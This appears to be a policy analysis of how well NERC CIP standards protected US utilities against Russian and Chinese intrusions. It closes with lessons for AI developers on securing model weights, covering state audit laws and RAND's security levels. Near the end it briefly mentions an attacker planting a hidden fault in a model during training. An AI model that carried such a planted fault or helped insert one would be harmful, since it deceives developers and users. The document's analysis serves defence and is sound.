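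"Outside" includes the utility's own offices. An engineer at head office needs a second factor to open a session on the control network, just as one working from home does. So in 2017, at a utility with medium-impact control systems, the real rule already covered sessions opened from the business network to the control network. An attacker with only a password could not have opened one through a compliant jump box.

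Under the assumption made here, the same rule would have covered logins to the office network. It would have blocked two of the three routes NCCIC identified, virtual private networks and remote desktop. The third, webmail, is less clear, because a company could argue that reading email in a browser is not a remote access session. If regulators accepted that argument, the attackers could still have read the victim's mail and written to colleagues from a real account, but they would have needed another way to reach the file servers.

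There is some evidence that a second factor would have worked against this group. At its July 2018 briefing, NCCIC asked victims to report any case in which the attackers had logged in through multi-factor authentication, probably because it knew of few such cases, if any. A second factor is not a complete defence, since attackers can trick users into approving a login or steal an open session.

The patching rule, CIP-007-6 R2, sets two deadlines. At least every 35 days, a utility must evaluate the security patches released since its last evaluation. Within another 35 days it must install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in another way. The longest wait before one of these happens is therefore:

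35 + 35 = 70 days

Meeting the deadline might have been only just fast enough for Littleton. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* describes the firewall flaw as a year old but does not say as of what date. If the flaw was a year old when the attackers entered, a compliant utility would have dealt with it long before. If it was a year old when the FBI called on 17 November 2023, the attackers entered between 76 and 103 days after it became known. A utility that used all the time allowed would then have dealt with it between 6 and 33 days before the break-in, assuming the patch came out when the flaw became known.

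The utility could also have complied by writing a plan instead of installing the patch. Whether that would have kept the attackers out depends on the plan. The flaw was in an internet-facing firewall and let the attackers in, so Lee's objection that most patches for industrial products remove no risk doesn't apply here. The rule would not have helped against the zero-days Volt Typhoon has used more recently.

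### Suppliers

Three supplier rules took effect on 1 October 2020. ReliabilityFirst had told companies to expect CIP-005-6 on 1 July, but FERC allowed an extra three months because of the pandemic.

CIP-005-6 requires a utility to be able to see suppliers' active remote sessions and cut them off. CIP-010-3 requires it to verify the source and integrity of new software when the maker provides a way of doing so. CIP-013-1 requires a written plan for managing supply chain risk, which a senior manager must approve at least every 15 months. In its purchasing, the utility must address six matters:

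- notice of security incidents at the supplier
- coordination of the response to those incidents
- notice when a supplier's employee should lose access
- disclosure of known flaws in the product
- verification of software and patches
- controls on the supplier's remote access

The software check might have stopped Havex, depending on how the maker did it. If the maker had published a digital fingerprint of each driver on its website, the attackers could have replaced the fingerprint along with the driver, since they had the site administrator's password. A digital signature made with a key stored elsewhere would have exposed the change. Neither check would have caught the SolarWinds compromise, because the attackers put their code into legitimate updates that came from SolarWinds itself.

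CIP-013 would have helped even less with the staging targets of 2017, since an excavating company in Oregon supplies nothing for high- or medium-impact systems. Suppliers also can't report incidents they don't know about. According to NCCIC, the attackers broke into one supplier in early 2016 and did nothing there for more than a year. That supplier might have had nothing to report, however strict its contract.

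The first versions of these rules also left out the machines that control and monitor access to the perimeter, such as login servers. In the order approving the rules on 18 October 2018, FERC called for them to cover these machines too, according to NERC's *CIP-005-7 Technical Rationale* (2020). The version that covers them took effect in October 2022.

### Inside the trusted zone

The measures that would have worked in 2017 all act at a network border, and none depends on knowing who is on the other side. A firewall can block outbound file-sharing traffic, and a login server can require a code. Each measure is either on or off, and the correct setting is the same at every utility, so a rule writer can describe it in a sentence.

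Attackers who live off the land use the tools already on a network once they are inside it. Administrators use the same tools, so a rule that banned these actions would stop them from working. A standard can require a utility to look for unusual sessions, but it can't specify in advance which sessions are unusual, because normal activity differs between networks.

FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023), which ordered NERC to write a monitoring standard, describes how little monitoring the existing rules required. CIP-005-6 R1.5 required utilities to look for malicious traffic only at the entry points of the perimeter, and only for high-impact systems and medium-impact systems at control centres. CIP-007-6 R4.1.3 required them to detect malicious code on individual devices but not to watch the traffic between devices. An attacker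 who was past the entry point and used no malicious code could therefore move around the network without triggering any detection that the rules required.

FERC cited the SolarWinds attack as an example of how attackers can bypass every control at the perimeter. A tainted update goes straight to a trusted server, which can then pass it on to other machines inside the network. FERC also worried that an employee with administrator rights could add accounts, delete logs and take data without anyone noticing.

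NERC responded with CIP-015-1. FERC's order approving it, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), sets out three requirements. A utility must monitor traffic inside the electronic security perimeter and detect and evaluate anomalous activity. It must keep the data connected with activity it has judged anomalous. It must also protect the data it collects from deletion or tampering. The standard covers all high-impact systems, and medium-impact systems reachable over a network from outside the perimeter.

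FERC approved CIP-015-1 but found it too narrow, again because it left out access-control machines outside the perimeter. Under the standard, a utility could monitor its control network closely without monitoring the domain controller, the server that checks passwords for that network. This gap is important because Volt Typhoon typically goes through the domain controller. FERC cited a test in which CISA's attack team got into an organisation through a compromised domain controller and avoided detection, partly because the organisation monitored its network too little.

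The utilities' trade associations opposed the extension, saying that companies were short of money, equipment and trained staff, and that monitoring more networks would produce so many false alarms that analysts would stop paying attention. The concern about staff is reasonable, since Littleton already had sensors when the FBI called but had not finished setting them up. FERC ordered the extension anyway, and Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) reports that FERC approved the resulting standard on 10 August 2026.

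A monitoring rule gives defenders a chance of noticing Volt Typhoon, which the older rules did not. Analysts differ on how good that chance is. An intruder who closely copies an administrator's habits may never look anomalous, in which case the utility does not have to keep the record of the traffic. Joe Slowik, who has since moved from Dragos to MITRE, is more optimistic. He pointed out that because Volt Typhoon avoids custom tools, a reliable way of spotting its behaviour would work against many other groups too. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the environments it assessed. It sells such monitoring, and its clients may not be typical, but the figure suggests that many companies have very little monitoring in place.

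### From a known weakness to an enforceable rule

The time taken to introduce two of these rules can be measured from when the weakness each addresses became public. For the supplier rule, the clearest starting point is the exposure of Havex in late June 2014. For the internal monitoring rule, it is the disclosure of the SolarWinds attack on 13 December 2020, since FERC relied on that example.

| Stage | Supplier rules | Internal monitoring |
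|---|---|---|
| Weakness becomes public | Late June 2014 | 13 December 2020 |
| FERC orders a standard | 21 July 2016 (25 months) | 19 January 2023 (25 months) |
| NERC submits it | 26 September 2017 (14 months) | 24 June 2024 (17 months) |
| FERC approves it | 18 October 2018 (13 months) | 26 June 2025 (12 months) |
| Auditors can first enforce it | 1 October 2020 (23 months) | 1 October 2028 (39 months) |
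| Total | 75 months, or 6 years 3 months | 93 months, or 7 years 9 months |

The supplier rules came too late for the second Russian campaign. NERC's *Cyber Security — Electronic Security Perimeter(s)* (2017), the first draft of CIP-005-6, is dated April 2017, the month before the emails to Wolf Creek. The rule on suppliers' remote sessions did not cover low-impact sites until April 2026, almost 12 years after Havex became public.

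The length of the delay for monitoring depends heavily on the start and end dates used. In March 2018, US-CERT reported that the Russians were using privileged accounts to reach domain controllers and other machines inside utilities, and recommended watching for unusual logins. October 2028 is about ten and a half years after that alert, but that date applies only to control centres. Plants and substations follow from 2030, and Dragos gives 1 October 2031 as the date when the extended standard applies in full, which is 10 years and 9 months after the SolarWinds disclosure.

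The longest stage for monitoring is the 39 months that companies get to comply after approval, partly because they have to install sensors in equipment across a wide area and some of the work requires planned shutdowns. Extending an existing standard can be quick. On 1 July 2026, NERC asked FERC to approve CIP-015-2, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), and FERC approved it 40 days later.

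Some companies act before a rule takes effect, but a reluctant one can wait out the whole delay before an auditor can do anything about it. That delay is longer than the five years for which Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks. Sources also disagree about when the revised standards that FERC approved in March 2026 take effect. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) gives 1 July 2028, three months later than the date in the law firm's summary cited earlier. Dragos also gives the July date, so it is probably right.

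### Documents and results

Critics say that audits reward a company for its documents rather than for keeping attackers out. CIP-013, for example, requires a utility to carry out a plan for managing supply chain risk, but states that the terms of a supplier's contract, and whether the supplier keeps to them, are outside the scope of that requirement. An auditor can confirm that the utility has a plan, that a manager approved it on time and that the purchasing department followed its procedure. The utility could get the same audit result even if an intruder were in the supplier's network.

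DHS and the FBI also seem to have thought that compliance reviews were not enough. In their March 2018 alert, they recommended an "independent security (as opposed to compliance) risk review".

Some of the most useful security measures are routine and easy to check. An auditor can check multi-factor login by inspecting a login server's settings or by watching whether the system asks an engineer for a code at sign-in. If it doesn't, the company gets no credit for a well-written policy. Every victim in NCCIC's account had a single-factor login, so enforcing multi-factor login on utilities' office networks would have made the stolen passwords nearly useless for opening a virtual private network or a remote desktop session.

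Audits do find problems of this kind. ReliabilityFirst's 2019 column on remote access reported compliance issues in this area at many companies. This shows that the auditors were looking at the right thing, and a company with no auditor would have had less reason to fix these problems. Critics could also take it as a sign that the rule alone was not enough, since many companies were not following it properly.

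A determined group would have looked for another way in. The Russians already had access to some suppliers, and Volt Typhoon gets past login controls by attacking the firewall itself. These methods take more skill, or more time per victim, than trying a list of stolen passwords. The Russians were approaching hundreds of organisations with widely available tools, so they would probably have broken into fewer if each one had taken more effort.

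The reply to the critics is therefore stronger for the Russian campaign, while the critics have the stronger case on suppliers and on attackers who are already inside. It matters more whether a rule describes something an auditor can see on the machine, as a rule requiring multi-factor login does, than whether it produces documents. For monitoring, an auditor can check that the sensors work and that somebody reviews the alerts, but not whether the reviewer is any good.

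### No rule, a broken rule or a defeated rule

"The standards failed" can mean that no rule applied to the breached system, that the company broke a rule that did apply, or that the attackers got past a measure that was properly in place. Extending the rules to more systems fixes the first problem, and tougher enforcement fixes the second. Neither stops attackers who can defeat the required measure, so that measure needs to be replaced or backed up with another.

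In the best-documented US cases, at Littleton and Wolf Creek, there was no CIP rule to break. The unnamed utilities whose jump boxes DHS called poorly protected may have broken one. If one of those jump boxes guarded a medium-impact control system and accepted a password alone after July 2016, the utility was in violation. If it guarded a low-impact site, no such rule applied, and even the weaker login rule in CIP-003-11 won't be enforceable until 1 July 2029, according to ReliabilityFirst.

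No public account shows attackers defeating a measure that a US utility had in place under the CIP standards. This may not have happened, or nobody may have published a case. The most likely example would be attackers using valid accounts to move around inside a compliant control network, since the rules in force still require so little inside those networks.

Some cases would be hard to classify even with full information. For example, a utility might postpone a firewall patch under a valid plan, and attackers might enter through the flaw a month later. The utility would have complied, but the attackers would have used a delay that the standard permits. It would be fairer to blame the wording of the standard than the utility or the auditor.

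To tell these failures apart, an investigator needs the victim's name and impact rating, along with its firewall rules, login settings and patch records from the day of the break-in. Those records would show whether the company was complying then, which an audit from two years earlier can't. The investigator also needs to know how the attackers logged in. If they supplied a second factor that the system required, they defeated the measure. If the system didn't require one, the measure was missing, and the impact rating shows whether the company had broken a rule.

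By the time a utility learns of an intrusion, the evidence may no longer exist. CIP-007-6 requires utilities to keep security event logs for 90 days at high-impact systems and medium-impact control centres. If this rule had applied to Littleton, the utility could have deleted the record of the attackers' entry about six months before the FBI called and still been compliant. US-CERT's 2018 alert recommended keeping critical systems' logs for at least a year, which would have been long enough to preserve that record.

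## What the absence of blackouts and public data can and cannot prove

As of November 2026, nobody had publicly attributed a US blackout to the Russian or Chinese campaigns. In March, McDonnell reported that the country had so far avoided a large-scale grid breach. In June, NERC found that the North American bulk grid had remained reliable in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. After computer failures grounded flights and disrupted banks in November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that they were "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack", according to AND Magazine's *Part 1*.

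Some critics dispute the claim that cyberattacks have caused no US blackouts. Control Global's *NERC Cyber Security Incident Reporting Is Obscuring The Truth* counts seven "cyber-related" US outages that affected at least 80,000 customers, and describes one case with 80,000 customers as a cyberattack. The count is the blog's own, and "cyber-related" can include accidental computer faults. The count is not evidence that Dragonfly or Volt Typhoon cut off anyone's power.

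Counting blackouts also misses smaller attacks. In July 2026, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days without a noticeable effect on the country's supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026).

### Why there may have been no blackout

One explanation for the absence of blackouts is that the defences held. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) describes a utility that received 20 alerts about failed logins to a medium-impact system. The attempts came through the utility's Intermediate System for remote access, and the attacker did not get in. This is better evidence for the standards than a year without blackouts, because it shows an attacker encountering a measure the standards require. But NERC does not identify the attacker, who may have been much less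 skilled than a state group.

Another explanation is that the attackers got in and chose to wait. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), analysts believe Volt Typhoon's campaign was preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. Robert Lee of Dragos said that what the overlapping group VOLTZITE took from US utilities in 2025 was useful only for disruption or destruction, not as intellectual property, according to SoylentNews. If he is right, the group had no reason to cause a blackout in peacetime, because doing so would have revealed its access and gained it little.

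The attackers may also have had access without yet being able to cause a blackout. An intruder with an engineer's password still has to learn which equipment matters, how the operators would respond and how to affect enough of the grid at once. Lee said VOLTZITE was already "getting inside the control loop", the system that manages a utility's industrial processes, so it may have done much of this work at some sites.

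All three explanations could be true at different utilities. The lack of a blackout helps little in choosing between them. Bayes' rule shows this by comparing how likely it is that no blackout would occur under each explanation. The percentages below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose a year without a blackout is 99% likely if the defences are holding, and 95% likely if attackers are inside and waiting. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

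0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

A year without a blackout therefore favours the defences by only 1.04 to 1. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely at the start of the year should end it 51% confident in the defences. Adding the possibility that attackers are inside but not yet able to cause a blackout changes little:

| Explanation | Chance of a year without a blackout | Belief before | Belief after |
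|---|---|---|---|
| Defences kept the attackers out | 99% | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| Attackers are inside and waiting | 95% | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| Attackers are inside but not yet able | 98% | 33.3% | 33.6% |

If each quiet year were an independent test that favoured working defences over waiting attackers by 1.04 to 1, it would take about 56 of them for the combined evidence to reach 10 to 1. But if the attackers are waiting for a war, the years before it are not independent tests, and even a long run of them is weak evidence that the defences work.

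A blackout caused by hackers would be much stronger evidence. Using the same figures, its probability is 1% if the defences are holding and 5% if attackers are inside and waiting, so it would favour the second explanation by 5 to 1.

The lack of a blackout does count against the more alarming claim that foreign hackers could black out part of the United States and were trying to. If such hackers had only a 10% chance of failing in a given year, a year without a blackout would favour working defences over that claim by almost 10 to 1. NERC's statement that no cyberattack had caused a loss of load is therefore a good response to that claim, but it does little to answer Senator King's question about whether the Russians were already inside US utilities.

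### When access becomes disruption

Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and again in 2016. The first attack affected 250,000 people, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, which mistakenly calls the attack Stuxnet. TyN Magazine's *Iberian blackout* reports that US and Ukrainian investigators described the 2015 attack as "synchronized and coordinated" and thought it probably followed extensive reconnaissance of the victims' networks. Officials blamed Russia, which was already in conflict with Ukraine over Crimea and the east of the country.

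The attackers in Ukraine therefore had detailed knowledge of the networks and a reason to use it. Dragonfly and Volt Typhoon have gathered similar knowledge of US networks, but neither Russia nor China has been openly at war with the United States. The comparison fits the view that these two groups are waiting, although two outages in one country are weak evidence of what another state would do.

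The attacks on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 show how quickly an intruder can go from access to damage. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs what happened at the smaller of the two heat and power plants:

| Time | What the attackers or staff did |
|---|---|
| 18 December | Attackers begin scanning the private mobile data network and get into the plant through a controller that still has its default password |
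| 21 December | They scan the plant's network, in one part starting with the SCADA system's address |
| 25 December | They connect to three of the controllers that run the plant's equipment |
| 29 December, about 5:30 a.m. | They return to the plant's network |
| About 7:00 a.m. | The attack on the control systems begins to disrupt the plant |
| About 7:30 a.m. | Staff start recovery work while the attackers are still connected |
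| About 10:10 a.m. | The attackers' activity in the plant ends |

The attackers stopped the plant's turbine only 11 days after first entering the plant. Plant staff said the attackers had switched the controllers to "stop" mode and locked them with a password. The attackers interrupted production even though their preparation was incomplete, since they also tried to reach some motor drives through the wrong network port.

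The attackers did not cause a blackout at any of the sites. CERT Polska thought they had enough access at the wind and solar farms to risk disrupting generation, but it found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid. Disrupting enough capacity at once to cause a large outage may therefore be harder than stopping a single machine, and attackers could be able to damage equipment years before they can cause such an outage.

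Long access did not guarantee success either. At the larger plant, security software flagged a probable password theft months before the attack, and on the day of the attack it stopped the destructive program on more than 100 machines. The software prevented damage from inside the network after the defences at its border had failed. In a count of blackouts, this plant would look the same as one that nobody had entered.

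The smaller plant also shows how an attack can pass for an accident. Maintenance was under way that day, so the company assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and it reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska treated the stoppage as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks. Resetting the controllers got the plant running again sooner but deleted their logs, and the investigation took more than three months. An isolated attack like this in the United States could stay on record as a contractor's error.

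The dispute over who attacked Poland affects how to interpret Dragonfly's restraint in the United States. CERT Polska blames Dragonfly, which, if correct, would mean the group is willing to destroy equipment when it has a reason to, and would support the view that it chose to wait in the US cases. But ESET and Dragos blame Sandworm, which had already carried out destructive attacks in Ukraine, and if they are right, we can learn little from the attack about Dragonfly's intentions.

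The attackers used infrastructure that CERT Polska linked to Dragonfly for much of the operation, from entering the networks to deploying the destructive programs. CERT Polska also found that one of those programs resembled Sandworm's earlier tools, but it thought the similarities were too general to identify the group, and it could not rule out that Sandworm took part. The infrastructure evidence is somewhat stronger, though one Russian group could have used another's hacked routers.

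### The comparison that a real test needs

Testing the audits requires sorting the companies that must follow the CIP standards into four groups, by whether they complied and whether attackers breached them.

| | Breached | Not breached |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | Unknown: investigators have not named most victims, and audit records are confidential | Unknown: some companies may have intruders that nobody has found |
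| **Not compliant** | Unknown: regulators withhold most violators' names, and most victims are unnamed | Unknown: violations are public mainly as totals, and intrusions may have gone undetected |

A lower share of breached companies in the first row than in the second would be evidence that the standards work. One breach at a compliant company would not prove them useless, just as one illness in a vaccinated patient does not prove a vaccine useless. Wolf Creek's office network and Littleton belong in neither row because the standards did not apply to them.

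Public figures give only rough totals. PolicyRisk reports that FERC based its estimate of the CIP paperwork burden on 1,492 US entities. In 2025, five of the standards accounted for more than 800 cases of noncompliance, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). One company can have many violations, so that figure does not give the number of companies in the second row.

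Even with the names, a researcher could not be sure which row a company belongs in, because an old audit does not show the company's condition on the day of the break-in. Counting self-reported violations can also mislead, because a company that checks carefully may report more of them than a careless one and could end up in the worse group despite being better run.

Sorting companies by whether they have been breached is just as difficult. Littleton would have counted as "not breached" until the FBI called. Reports of breaches can also be wrong. In January 2017, CNET's *US warns of 'imminent' cyberattack threat on electrical grid* noted that a report of Russian hackers breaking into a Vermont utility might have been baseless.

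Undetected intrusions would be a particular problem if compliant companies were better at finding them. In the following invented example, compliance reduces the true breach rate from 5% to 2%, but compliant companies find 80% of their intruders and the others only 30%:

| | Companies | Actually breached | Breaches found | Apparent breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 16 | 1.6% |
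| Not compliant | 400 | 20 (5%) | 6 | 1.5% |

The compliant companies look slightly worse even though attackers breached them far less often. The opposite error is also possible, for example if companies that are careless about the rules are more likely to have an intrusion that someone notices. Publishing the victims' names would help, but a comparison of known victims could still give the wrong answer.

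### What the 2018 reporting order produced

On 19 July 2018, FERC issued Order No. 848 to improve the data. Under the earlier rule, FERC (2018) explained, companies had to report a cyber incident only if it had compromised or disrupted a reliability task. FERC directed NERC to extend reporting to attempts, including attempts to compromise an electronic security perimeter or certain systems that control or monitor access to it. The new standard, CIP-008-6, took effect on 1 January 2021, and companies filed two reports that year, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024. None of the 16 was what NERC calls a "Reportable" incident, meaning an actual compromise or disruption. In 2025 companies filed one report, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). These low figures don't show that attackers rarely try, because companies could decide for themselves what to count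 as an attempt. NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022), which drew on compliance records and a questionnaire sent to about 30 companies, found that the standard let each company use subjective criteria. NERC's staff recommended a minimum threshold that would still leave out every routine port scan and phishing email, and NERC has since been working on a revision.

Even a clear threshold would miss an attacker who logs in with a valid password and behaves like an employee. Two of the three reports from 2024 were about failed logins, which are much easier to notice than successful ones. NERC also labels the companies A, B and C in its public summary, so a researcher can't match the incidents to audit records.

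### How to measure the effect of audits

Independent researchers would first need confidential access to the government's victim lists and NERC's audit records. For each breached utility, they could select several others with similar size, equipment and impact ratings, and compare what auditors had found at each before the date of the breach. Size matters because a large utility has more machines to protect and more audited requirements to violate, and it probably attracts more attackers.

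Real breaches may be too rare for a firm answer. If the true breach rates were 2% and 5%, as in the example above, a study would need about 585 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 1,170 is more than three quarters of the companies in FERC's estimate. This standard calculation also assumes that investigators find every intrusion, so they would need to search every company in the sample with the same tools, whether or not it had reported anything.

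CISA has begun assessments that could supply some of these data. Its CI Fortify programme is in a pilot phase, POWER reports, but gives priority to infrastructure that matters for defence. The results could provide a lot of information about those sites without being typical of the industry. A random sample would have to include utilities that nobody considers important, such as Littleton before 2023.

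Simulated attacks would provide more data in less time, because researchers would not have to wait for a state group to choose a victim. Regulators could randomly choose which utilities to audit this year and which to audit next year, then send the same test teams to both groups before the second round of audits. The teams would record whether they reached the control network's border, how long it took and whether the utility noticed. If they got into 40% of the audited utilities and 60% of the others, testing about 95 utilities in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

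This experiment would measure the effect of a recent audit, not the effect of having audits, since a utility expecting one next year is probably preparing already. Test teams also work for weeks rather than years, and they would have to stop before touching live equipment. They could better measure how hard it is to break into a utility than how long a patient intruder could stay.

The new rules for low-impact sites offer a way to study the combined effect of rules, audits and fines. Test teams could try to break into a sample of these sites before CIP-003-11 becomes enforceable and again afterwards, and do the same at similar local distribution utilities that the standards don't cover. Suppose they got into 60% of the low-impact sites before and 35% after, while their success rate at the comparison utilities fell from 65% to 55%. The low-impact sites improved by 25 percentage points, but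 10 of those points would probably have been gained anyway, which leaves an estimated effect of 15 points. The first round would have to happen well before July 2029, because many companies will install the required measures before auditors can enforce them.

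## What the utility cases predict for AI developers

AI developers will soon face audits too, though the first mandatory ones in the United States don't begin until 2028. Until then, the utilities' record is one of the few guides to what such audits can achieve. The most valuable thing to steal from a developer is the file that holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies it can run the model.

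### The audits that developers face

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, goes furthest. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

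The act requires the framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders, but it doesn't specify what kind of attacker the protection has to withstand. The developer chooses its own measures, and the auditor checks whether it carried them out. A developer whose framework was written to stop petty criminals could therefore get a clean report even if a foreign intelligence service could easily copy the weights. The first CIP standards gave utilities similar freedom by allowing "reasonable business judgment", which FERC told NERC to remove.

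A developer has to report unauthorised access to a model's weights to the state only if the access "results in death or bodily injury", and then has 72 hours to do so. Theft alone does not have to be reported, because copying a file does not immediately injure anyone.

California and New York also require large developers to publish such a framework, California through its main law on these models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York through its RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' core requirements are substantially the same, including the one on protecting weights. But neither California nor New York requires developers to hire an auditor.

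California added two laws about the auditors themselves in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria for recognising expert auditors of AI risk by 1 January 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require any developer to undergo an audit, and it doesn't mention weights or attackers. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have set "advanced safety" standards above the legal minimum, but the legislature dropped them. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and requires them to be independent of the companies they check, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

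Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act's preamble mentions model theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks each company to specify which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the company decides whether to add foreign states.

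US federal oversight is voluntary. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking President Trump to release the still-confidential framework for these reviews. Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

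| Measure | Outside audit of the developer | Covers theft of weights | Names an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Required every year from 2028 | Yes, for "unreleased" weights | No |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Yes, in the published framework | No |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Not required; regulates the auditors | No | No |
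| EU AI Act and code of practice | No annual audit in the act | Yes | The company names its own |
| White House accord | Promised, not legally binding | Not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms |

None of these measures has an equivalent of the NRC's design basis threat for nuclear plants. In that respect they resemble the CIP standards.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways of stealing weights and sorts hacking operations into five categories by their resources and skill. It draws on interviews with security staff at AI companies, national security officials and other experts. Each of its security levels (SLs) describes a system that should stop one more category of attacker than the level below.

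| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of defence | Testing that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Not specified | Outside reviews and rewards for reported flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | An elite outside team with access to the design and code |
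| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | 4 | Attempts to steal the weights, by testers who know how intelligence agencies work |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | An active search for flaws that nobody has reported |

RAND stressed that these lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected developers to need help from the national security agencies.

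RAND also made the comparison with utilities, citing US intelligence's conclusion that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND inferred that the rules and resources for those sectors do not reliably keep foreign states out. That inference is fair for infrastructure as a whole, but it combines utilities under audited rules with those that have none, and most of the identifiable breached systems were not subject to audited CIP rules. RAND also listed US nuclear power plants among the well-defended organisations that had suffered severe breaches, but its source dates from 2015, so RAND can't have been referring to the later breach at Wolf Creek.

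RAND's scale ranks operations rather than countries. The Russian attackers of 2017 mostly used common tools and emailed more than 500 organisations in a few months, so they can't have spent much effort on each one. For SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Multi-factor login would probably have blocked much of the 2017 campaign. That shows it stops a low-effort state operation, but not that a developer with similar measures has reached SL4.

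### What developers say about state attackers

Developers generally do not publish the security level they have reached. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* could only estimate the companies' levels because they were "not publicly stated anywhere". The post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most of them at SL2 or SL3, but this is an outside estimate and may be out of date.

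Some companies have said which attackers they were not yet trying to stop. Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, since rewritten, the security standard for its most capable models at the time did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In its framework that year, Google DeepMind recommended protection at about SL4 for a model that could fully automate its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 for almost the same case, a company close to automating its research, because they expect other states to have strong reasons to steal or sabotage such a model.

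The document is a first draft by a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but this doesn't mean that either endorses the whole text. The task force wants a company to be able to switch on this level of security within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

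The central idea is a "weight enclave", a small group of machines in a single building that hold the weights and run only approved code. The enclave is part of a larger network that has no connection to the internet. A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. Thiergart and colleagues admit to several gaps, including that the commercial AI chips they reviewed lack some of the protections they want. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without the government.

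Security staff at leading developers are therefore helping to plan for the most capable state attackers. Given the task force's target date, the first Illinois auditors will probably visit companies that cannot yet stop such attackers, and the auditors will have no legal reason to report this as a violation.

### Theft and disruption

Like the attackers in Ukraine and Poland, an intruder at a utility still has a lot to do before he can cause a blackout, but the theft of a model is complete once its weights are copied. According to RAND in 2024, a thief who wants to use the weights needs only to know the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights, and to have computers to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

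The years without disruption to the grid are therefore no reassurance to an AI developer. Attackers inside a utility may be waiting for a war to use their access, but someone who steals a model's weights can use them immediately. The developer's own copy keeps working as before, so if a foreign agency runs the stolen model on its own computers, the developer may see no sign of it.

The thefts are the better precedent for AI developers. The Russians wanted control-system documents and took them from business servers. At Littleton, the intruders obtained maps, SCADA documents and substation logins. If the test is whether they prevented theft, the defences at these companies failed, whether or not anybody lost power.

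Recovery also differs between utilities and AI developers. Littleton could still remove its intruders after federal officials had watched them for another month. Nobody can take back copied weights, so an AI developer could lose everything it was trying to protect during a month of watching. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

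The comparison with blackouts still holds for sabotage. An attacker who wants to plant a hidden fault in a model must learn how the company trains and tests it, then change something unnoticed. That takes time after entry, which defenders could use to find him. Stolen weights also lose value as better models appear, so a theft may do less lasting damage than its suddenness suggests.

### How AI developers differ from utilities

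A utility has equipment at hundreds of sites, some of it decades old, whereas a developer's best models are a few very large files. RAND expects the files' size to make copying easier to notice or prevent. Most employees also don't need to read the weights directly, because they can use the model through software without getting a copy of the file.

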